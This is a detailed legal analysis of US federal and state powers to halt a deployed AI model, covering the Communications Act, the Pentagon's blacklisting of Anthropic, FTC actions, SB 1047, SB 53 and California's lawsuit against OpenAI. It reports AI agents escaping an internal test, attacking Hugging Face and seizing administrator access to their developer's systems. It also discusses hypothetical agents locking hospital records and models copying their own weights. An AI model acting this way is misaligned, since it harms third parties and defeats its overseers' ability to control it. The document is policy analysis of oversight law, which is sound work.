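Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (section 606 in the U.S. Code) is the closest thing in federal law to an off switch. Subsection (c) lets the President, after proclaiming a war or national emergency, shut down radio stations and devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress was thinking of enemy bombers homing in on transmitters. LawAI notes that the definition of a device could arguably cover most computers and servers, but it doubts that courts would accept this and says that no president has ever used the power.

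Subsection (d) fits a data centre better because it covers facilities for "wire communication", which the Act defines broadly enough to include equipment and services incidental to sending signals by cable. The President may close such a facility if he considers it necessary for national security and defence. However, the trigger is narrower, because he must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. The power lapses no later than six months after that state or threat ends.

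That condition could be met in practice, since the United States was at war with Iran in 2026. The subsection doesn't expressly require the facility to be connected to the war, but a judge would probably be suspicious of a president who used a conflict in the Middle East to justify closing a data centre in Virginia over a software fault. Closing the building or its network links would also cut off every other service there, and a developer with servers elsewhere could move the model.

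### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

LawAI thought the government might use its purchasing power to promote safety, for example by requiring contractors to have their models reviewed before release. In 2026 the Pentagon used procurement law against a company because of limits the company had placed on its own model.

The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 and by September was insisting on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company two notices designating it a supply-chain risk. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic*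 (2026) reports that Anthropic was the first American company the government had publicly designated this way.

Hegseth issued each notice under a different statute, and courts have ruled differently on the two notices. The first statute, section 3252 of title 10, concerns Pentagon contracts for military information systems. Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the designation made under it in March and ruled against the government in August, finding that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. Her permanent injunction remains in place.

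Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader and could lead to exclusion across the civilian government. It lets an agency exclude a supplier over the risk that someone may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under this section. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, and did not require hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

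Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, including by the full court. On 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in effect until the full court agrees to rehear the case.

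An exclusion takes a model away from the government and its suppliers but gives the government no say over other customers. Agencies can demand certifications from contractors and order them to remove Anthropic's products from the systems they use for covered contracts, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. Anthropic executives put the possible cost in the billions of dollars. Everyone else could keep using Claude, and Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public three months after Hegseth's notices.

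The ruling may even discourage developers from building in the ability to shut down their models. The Justice Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions risked disabling military systems during operations, and the appeals court focused on a supplier's potential to deny or limit functions that the government needs. A developer that can cut off any customer immediately has that potential, though Congress might see the same ability as a basic safety requirement.

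### The FTC and the deletion of models

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It applies to domestic companies, requires no emergency and has no exception for software. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers. A developer that advertised an agent as safe while knowing that it broke into other people's systems might be liable on both grounds.

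The FTC has made companies destroy models. It accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC's reasoning was that a company should not keep what it had made from data it had no right to use.

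That reasoning has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. It could require a developer to delete a harmless model trained on improperly obtained data, but it would give the FTC no claim against a dangerous model trained on lawfully obtained data.

The Rite Aid case is more relevant because the FTC objected to what the system did. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or accused customers the system had wrongly flagged. In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement that banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The settlement also required the company to delete the images it had collected and the models derived from them.

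Neither case shows that the FTC could stop a frontier model quickly. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could impose deletion on an unwilling defendant. Rite Aid had ended the programme in 2020, three years before the settlement. Both systems also did one fairly narrow job, so the FTC did not have to weigh the harm against millions of unrelated uses.

In urgent cases, the FTC would rely on section 13(b) of the same Act, which lets it ask a federal district court for a temporary restraining order or preliminary injunction if it has reason to believe that a company is violating or about to violate the law. The judge weighs the FTC's chance of eventually winning against the other interests at stake. If the FTC has not yet filed its own administrative complaint when the order is issued, it must do so within twenty days at most, or the order dissolves.

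A lawyer could say in advance who would issue such an order, how it would bind the company and how an appeal would work. It is much harder to predict whether a judge would rule that offering the model at all is "unfair", or only offering it without a particular safeguard. The developer would point to the benefits to harmless users, which the law requires the court to consider, so an order to disable the dangerous capability seems more likely than one to suspend the whole model. LawAI also reports that commentators think section 5 would be an "awkward tool" for national-security dangers such as weapons development, with which the FTC has little experience.

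The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Each subpoena is more than fifty pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath (The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The request for marketing materials suggests that officials are considering a deception case as well as an unfairness case. The subpoenas require the companies to provide evidence but do not require them to stop running their models.

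### What a judge could order without a new statute

Federal judges can act within hours. Under the ordinary rules of civil procedure, a judge may issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to fourteen days, and the judge can extend it once for good cause. But the government still needs a legal claim and can't get an order just by making a general assertion that a model is dangerous.

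Section 1345 of title 18 lets the Attorney General sue to stop an ongoing fraud, and the court may take whatever action is warranted to prevent continuing and substantial injury. In 2011 the Justice Department relied partly on this section against Coreflood, a network of infected computers that criminals used to steal banking details. A federal judge in Connecticut allowed the government to put its own server in place of the criminals' and send the infected computers a command to stop running the malicious program. The government might be able to use the same section against a model that was defrauding people, but a case in which a model disabled a water plant might involve no fraud.

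A court could also halt a model under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. The Act lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation seek an injunction if the conduct meets certain conditions, such as causing at least $5,000 in losses within a year. It defines "person" to include a government entity, so a government agency could sue if an AI agent broke into its systems, as could a private victim such as Hugging Face. Prosecutors could also ask a judge for a warrant to seize servers used to commit the crime.

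Most hacking offences require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told its agents to attack Hugging Face. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for harm from any resulting hacks. But the News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that legal experts warn that Congress and the courts did not develop anti-hacking and product-liability law with AI models in mind.

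The government might also seek an injunction without relying on a statute. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a railway strike, reasoning that the federal government could protect interstate commerce and the mails from obstruction. The same reasoning could plausibly apply to an AI agent that was shutting down payment networks. Later courts have been wary of extending *Debs*, so a government lawyer would probably add it as a second argument.

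Courts can review a shutdown order even if the President issues it himself. When Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. A presidential order to switch off a model would face the same objection if no statute authorized it.

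### What the White House has declined to create

Executive Order 14,409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework in which the government may examine an advanced model for up to thirty days before release, according to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq. Section 3(c) says nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. As Perez points out, it does not say who may order a deployed model to stop.

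The disclaimer only prevents officials from using that section as a source of licensing power. It does not limit their authority under other statutes, as the export letter to Anthropic showed ten days later.

In late September, Trump and the leading AI companies agreed to the White House accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that he called "morally binding". According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no term about halting a model. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody has said which agency will judge compliance or what would count as a violation.

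Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology. Its head, Jay Clayton, wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Scott Kupor, a vice-chair, has said the group will work through the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission under existing laws.

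Another of its leaders, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, told a reporter in October that the administration would use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. SBS's Korean account of the interview, *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것*, lists his examples as limits on exports of technology that would help adversaries, full export controls, and restrictions on foreign nationals' use of the software. All of these concern foreigners, and he did not mention a power to halt a model domestically.

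The Cato Institute took his remarks as proof that any president could pull a model from the market "on a whim". Perez finds that American law has not assigned the power to halt a model. Perez is closer to the truth about the statutes, since most contain a condition that a purely domestic case would not meet. But Cato has a point about practice, because a company that depends on foreign customers, federal contracts and official goodwill may obey a demand it could have defeated in court.

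### A domestic emergency

Suppose an American company hosts an AI agent in Virginia and rents it only to verified American businesses for office work. The agent starts breaking into hospital networks and locking patient records. No foreign government or hacker is involved. The company believes it can fix the fault while the service runs and refuses to suspend it.

Officials would probably phone the company first. Clayton says that when the government learned Anthropic's agents had submitted twenty incomplete visa applications during testing, it immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a recurrence. This section assumes that the company refuses.

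The Commerce Department could send an export-control letter that afternoon, but it would reach only the developer's foreign employees. The Pentagon could move to exclude the developer from its contracts, but that would not help the hospitals. Officials could also ask the data centre's owner to cut off the servers, which may be the fastest lawful route. But the owner would decide under its own contract with the developer, and it too could refuse.

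The FTC and the Justice Department would have to go to court. If they had good evidence and the FTC's commissioners voted quickly, a judge might issue a restraining order within a day or two. That estimate is optimistic, because the FTC had been investigating the AI companies since the summer and was still demanding documents in mid-October. Hospitals could bring their own suits under the hacking statute, perhaps sooner.

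The company's refusal would help the government's case. Before the first call, its executives could say they didn't know what the agent was doing. If they kept it running afterwards, prosecutors could much more easily argue that the company was knowingly causing the damage, and a judge would be more willing to approve a seizure warrant. But a warrant for particular servers wouldn't cover copies of the model on other servers.

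Meanwhile, the President could sign an order under the Defense Production Act or the Communications Act within hours. The company would challenge it the same day, and the government would have to defend an untested reading of an old statute, possibly while the agent was still running. An official who thought the agent posed an emergency would have to go to a judge, whereas Elwell, as acting FAA administrator, could ground the 737 MAX on his own judgment that an emergency existed.

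## What would California's SB 1047 have required, and why was it vetoed?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. It would not have let any state official order a shutdown. The Attorney General could have sued a developer that broke the rules and asked a judge for an injunction, so an emergency would still have gone to court, as it would under federal law today. Unlike federal lawyers, however, the Attorney General would have had a statute written for frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and did not mention shutdowns in his explanation.

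### Which models the bill covered

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before it passed. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on more data, would have become the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

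Nobody was known to have trained a model that large. *SB 1047* (2024), a June staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold by regulation. The $100 million minimum would have risen with inflation, but only the legislature could have lowered it.

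Most of the duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would have been a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. The wording on autonomous models avoids the problem of intent in federal hacking law.

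### The duty to be able to shut down

SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. This meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, so a company could not have complied by closing its public chatbot while other copies kept running on its servers. Because the duty began before training, it also covered models that no customer had used. If the bill had been law in July 2026 and OpenAI's models had exceeded its thresholds, OpenAI would have needed a way to stop the agents that broke out of its internal test.

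Each developer would also have had to write a safety protocol describing in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. It would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. The developer could choose the conditions, but would then have had to implement the protocol "as written". For example, if a company had promised to shut down any model that copied its own weights to an outside server, keeping a model running after it did so would have broken state law as well as the company's own policy.

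The weakness is that a developer would have had good reason to write narrow or vague shutdown conditions. It could also have revised them later, as long as it published any material change and sent it to the Attorney General within thirty days. Developers would have faced some pressure to write broader and clearer conditions, because outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those for similarly powerful models.

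SB 1047 would have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The FAA had a similar concern when it let airborne 737 MAX jets continue to their next landing. The FAA wrote the exceptions into its order, but SB 1047 would have left the developer to decide what to do if stopping and continuing were both dangerous. A company that did not want to shut down could have cited this duty as a reason to delay.

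The bill placed a parallel duty on companies that operate large computing clusters, the linked machines on which developers train models. It covered clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, a speed at which reaching 10^26 operations would take about twelve days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to verify the customer's identity and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

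This would have given a second company the means to stop a model if the developer could not or would not. However, that company would not have had to say when it would use this power, or consider the effect on critical infrastructure before using it. A cloud company that only ran a finished model, using less computing power than training requires, might have had no duty at all. The fine for a first violation would have been at most $50,000, which is trivial for a large cloud company.

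The developer's duties also would not have applied to a product to the extent that they would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a federal contract. This exception seems more important now than it did in 2024, because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes it easy to imagine a defence contract that forbids a supplier to interrupt service. Such a term would have overridden the bill's shutdown duty.

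### What the state could have compelled

The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations and guidance on thresholds, audits and the prevention of critical harm. The board would have had no power to issue orders about a particular model. Only the Attorney General could have enforced the developers' duties, by filing a civil suit.

To win a fine against a developer, the Attorney General would have had to show that a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. The bill allowed injunctions for any violation, without the condition that applied to fines, so the Attorney General could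 have sought one before anybody was hurt.

Accounts of the bill often missed the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the Attorney General could hold developers liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, which describes the fines but omits injunctions. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, a defence of the bill, described new limits on when the Attorney General could sue as its most significant amendment, but in the enrolled text those limits apply only to fines. The blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* was more accurate, saying that without critical harm there would be "only injunctive relief". However, the fines did not require harm on that scale, and an injunction is more useful than a fine for stopping a model.

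The provision that best fits a deployed model would have banned developers from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. A developer makes a hosted model available every day that it keeps the service running, so the Attorney General could have argued that a model which seemed safe at launch became unlawful to offer once evidence of danger emerged. Legislators probably had the initial release in mind, however, and no court has considered this reading. The ban would have exempted use solely for training or reasonable evaluation. To stop an internal test, the Attorney General would have had to argue that the test was unreasonable, that the developer had ignored its protocol, or that it had breached its general duty of reasonable care.

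The Attorney General would have had evidence sooner than the FTC, which has to subpoena it. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning about them. Reportable incidents included the escape of model weights and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have protected employees who reported such dangers to the state.

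Because the bill set no special test for injunctions, a judge would have applied California's ordinary one, which weighs the state's chance of winning against the harm to each side. This test somewhat favours the government. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), when a public body shows that it will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, as a developer about to lose its main product would try to do.

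The June version of the bill expressly allowed a judge to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat. Legislators later removed both the named remedies and the requirement of harm or an imminent threat for injunctions. They kept a clause allowing "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown. The developer would have asked for a narrower order, such as disabling one capability. Legislators also dropped the June version's provision for official guidance on which AI incidents might amount to a state of emergency.

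Perez cites the bill's definition of "full shutdown" as an example of kill-switch rhetoric in legislation. His criticism of that vocabulary is fair when applied to the shutdown duty but less fair to the bill as a whole, which specified who could sue and for what.

SB 1047 could have applied to the earlier example of an AI agent that locks hospital records while its developer refuses to suspend it, if the developer also sold the service in California. If the company's protocol listed attacks on hospitals as a reason for a shutdown, the Attorney General could have gone to court that day and cited it. Otherwise, the state would have had to prove an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, which is much harder to do quickly. A judge would have decided in either case, so this power is closer to the Labor Secretary's over dangerous workplaces than to the FAA's over aircraft,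 although the Labor Secretary needs an imminent danger and the Attorney General would not have. If the Attorney General chose not to sue, the hospitals could not have enforced the bill themselves.

### Why the duty stopped at copies the developer controlled

An earlier definition of "full shutdown" covered all copies and derivatives on computers held by the original developer or by a cluster operator, with a confusing exception for certain licences. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) objected that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into the models and might be liable for uses they could not control. It argued that this would make it harder for them to publish weights.

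The Assembly committee responded by excluding derivatives outside the developer's control. It explained that a developer could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs the model, so that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the June hearing, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. The final text applied the same limit to both the original model and its derivatives.

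These changes resolved the technical objection, since no developer would have had to do the impossible, but the worry about liability remained. Before publishing weights, a developer would still have had to consider whether other people could modify the model to cause critical harm, and such modifications can require very little training data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples. Those examples amount to roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million. Publishing a model could therefore have been unlawful even if the model behaved safely as released.

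Open-weight developers had reason to see this as a heavy burden, but no one can stop an open-weight model once it is published. A legislature that exempts published copies from the shutdown duty, as California's sensibly did, must either impose some test before release or accept that it has no control over these models.

The final text was also muddled about cheap modifications. According to thezvi, the original developer remained responsible for a version that someone else fine-tuned for less than $10 million. But the enrolled bill counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and stayed within the limit on computing operations, which, read literally, leaves out the cheap versions. A court would probably have avoided that result, since the legislature asked for the bill to be "liberally construed" and releasing the original model could still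 count as materially enabling the harm.

### Passage and opposition

The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate approved the changes 30–9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding Newsom's veto would have required two-thirds of each house, which in the 80-member Assembly is 54 votes, six more than the bill had received. The legislature did not override it.

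Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill. In their joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they called the veto a setback for responsible AI development. Among leading researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, opposed it along with Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. Elon Musk supported it and OpenAI opposed it. Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi and Ami Bera, who later questioned Kessler about the Anthropic export order.

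Some of the industry's objections led to changes in the bill. An early draft let developers exempt a model by certifying before training that it would have no hazardous capabilities. CalChamber pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and the committee removed the exemption. CalChamber still opposed the final bill. Its *Floor Alert* (2024) called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and argued for a national approach, noting that many CalChamber members had signed voluntary commitments at the White House.

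SB 1047 would have let the state ask a judge to stop a violation before an injury occurred, whereas tort law, the law of civil wrongs, mostly helps victims recover money afterward. The bill's defenders understated this change when they said it would require little. The committee noted that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Brookings argued that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under tort law and that the bill mainly clarified what this meant for frontier models.

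### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He objected to how the bill selected models and to the evidence behind it. He did not criticise the shutdown duty or the Attorney General's powers, so his veto gives little indication of whether he opposed halting dangerous models.

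His first complaint was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. The gap was real. The state could have lowered the computing threshold from 2027, but a dangerous model that cost $50 million to train would still have been outside the law. The committee had warned that legislators might need to revisit the cost minimum if computing became cheaper. But the gap was a reason to extend the bill to smaller models, and the veto left larger models without a shutdown duty as well.

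Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. A law based on use could have covered a small model that controlled equipment in a chemical plant, which SB 1047 would have missed, and might have let a regulator stop that one use without affecting other users.

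Regulating by use would have worked badly for a dangerous general-purpose model, because the developer does not know in advance what people will do with it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon may be using an ordinary subscription at home, which no list of high-risk settings would include. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, not in a hospital, bank or power station. The "basic functions" are also hard to separate from the dangerous ones, since Fable 5 could answer a cooking question or write exploit code with the same weights. To cover such a model, a use-based law would have to treat nearly every use as high-risk, which would amount to regulating the model itself.

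Newsom's last objection was that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He had a point. Legislators were writing rules for models that did not yet exist, and the release ban would have required difficult predictions about what those models might do. The shutdown duty depended much less on prediction, because a developer loses little by being able to stop a model even if it never needs to. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He signed SB 53, a narrower successor to Wiener's bill, in 2025, and changed his position in 2026.

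## What can US states order now, and what does California propose?

No US state's frontier AI law appears to let an official order the shutdown of a deployed model. California, New York and Illinois require various combinations of disclosure, incident reporting and audits. A state attorney general who wants a model halted has to sue under older, more general law, as California's did against OpenAI in November 2026. Two days after that suit, Governor Newsom released a proposal that would let the state order an emergency shutdown and defend it before a judge afterwards. The proposal had not become law as of 4 December.

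### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever their training cost. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. In September 2025, a committee analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch" approach that relies on transparency.

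The law California enacted does not require developers to be able to shut their models down. An earlier draft, which the State Assembly analysed in July 2025, would have required them to disclose whether they could. The enacted version requires them only to describe how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents, so a company could include a detailed shutdown plan or not mention shutdowns.

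*California SB 53* (2025) counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

The reporting rules have a similar gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. At a hearing in August 2026, Cal OES official Jonathan Snow said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

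The Attorney General or Cal OES may pass the reports they receive to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public-records law, so a hospital or bank that depends on the model could not use that law to obtain one. SB 53 does not give anyone who receives a report the power to stop the model it describes.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a breach of SB 53, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The enforcement section does not mention injunctions, but California's Unfair Competition Law may provide one, because it lets a court stop any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Courts treat a breach of almost any other statute as "unlawful", and a large developer breaches SB 53 if it ignores its own framework. If a large developer promised in its framework to suspend a model under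 certain conditions and then kept it running when those conditions were met, the Attorney General could ask a judge to enforce the promise.

No court has ruled on that argument, and a developer would reply that the legislature chose fines as the remedy. The argument also works only if the company made such a promise. SB 1047 would at least have required developers to state in writing when they would shut a model down.

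### The ban that New York dropped

New York came closer to creating a power to halt models, but then dropped it. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general could have asked a judge for an injunction. Deployment included a developer's own use of a model, except for training and evaluation, so the ban would have applied to some models that customers had never used.

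Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 72 hours and register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

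New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's fifteen days, but the loss of New York's ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk matters more for a halt. An attorney general who sues under the amended RAISE Act will be enforcing a duty to publish, report or register, and a court order to file a late report does not stop a model. An older law, section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, also lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. That power is broad, but it requires illegal acts, and the RAISE Act no longer makes it illegal in itself to deploy an unreasonably risky model.

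Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same group. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes it and New York's law as similar to SB 53, which it calls "a requirement for transparency rather than regulatory control". An Illinois official trying to stop a model would probably start with the state's consumer-fraud law, which lets the attorney general seek an injunction.

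### Auditors without a power to stop

Newsom signed two more California AI laws in 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to Random Lengths News.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, as CalMatters points out, but the laws could still indirectly help officials halt a model. An official who wants a court order needs evidence, and at present the model's developer holds most of it. A qualified outsider who had already tested the model could give a judge better evidence than the two sides' competing claims. But if the developer has not invited an auditor in, there may be no such evidence when an emergency comes.

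### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit centres on the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Bonta also alleges that agents got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information and gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), he says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly.

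OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. That may be true, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar hacking by their own systems. But it works better as a complaint about fairness than as a legal defense, because a company does not escape liability by showing that its competitors did the same thing.

Bonta relies on two old kinds of claim, unfair competition and public nuisance. KPBS reports that he wants the court to stop OpenAI from continuing the conduct and to order it to pay damages. TheWrap describes the first request as "court-ordered changes to the company's practices". Neither account mentions a request to take a particular model offline. A judge could grant both requests and leave every model in use by ordering OpenAI to pay damages, monitor its agents properly and keep them off the open internet.

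A court could go further if Bonta asked it to. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge may make any order necessary to prevent an unfair practice. California judges can also issue temporary restraining orders, though they must normally hold a hearing within fifteen days. The presumption from *IT Corp.*, which helps a public body that is likely to win, also applies in these cases.

The state has used these powers against a technology company's central business before. In May 2020 California's attorney general and three city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as contractors instead of employees. A judge granted a preliminary injunction on 10 August, and both companies threatened to shut down in the state. Ten days later an appeals court put the injunction on hold. The court upheld it in October, in *People v. Uber Technologies* (2020), but voters exempted the companies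 in November. The case shows that a judge will grant an order that threatens a company's main product, but also that the process can be slow, since the state needed three months to get the order.

Bonta's nuisance claim is less predictable. A public nuisance has to affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, and OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company doesn't meet that test. The other incidents in the complaint and its warning about attacks on power grids and hospitals help the state. California's courts are also fairly receptive to such claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint manufacturers responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI kept testing stronger models despite evidence that its security could not contain them seems meant to show similar knowledge.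 The claim might fail in other states. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer in 2021, reasoning that nuisance law was not meant for the sale of lawful products.

Florida is testing similar claims against a model in public use. On 1 June 2026, its attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation. The complaint from the Florida Attorney General's Office asks the court to stop OpenAI's alleged practices "in the State of Florida" and to abate the nuisance. If Florida wins, the judge will have to decide whether changes to ChatGPT are enough or whether OpenAI must stop offering it in the state.

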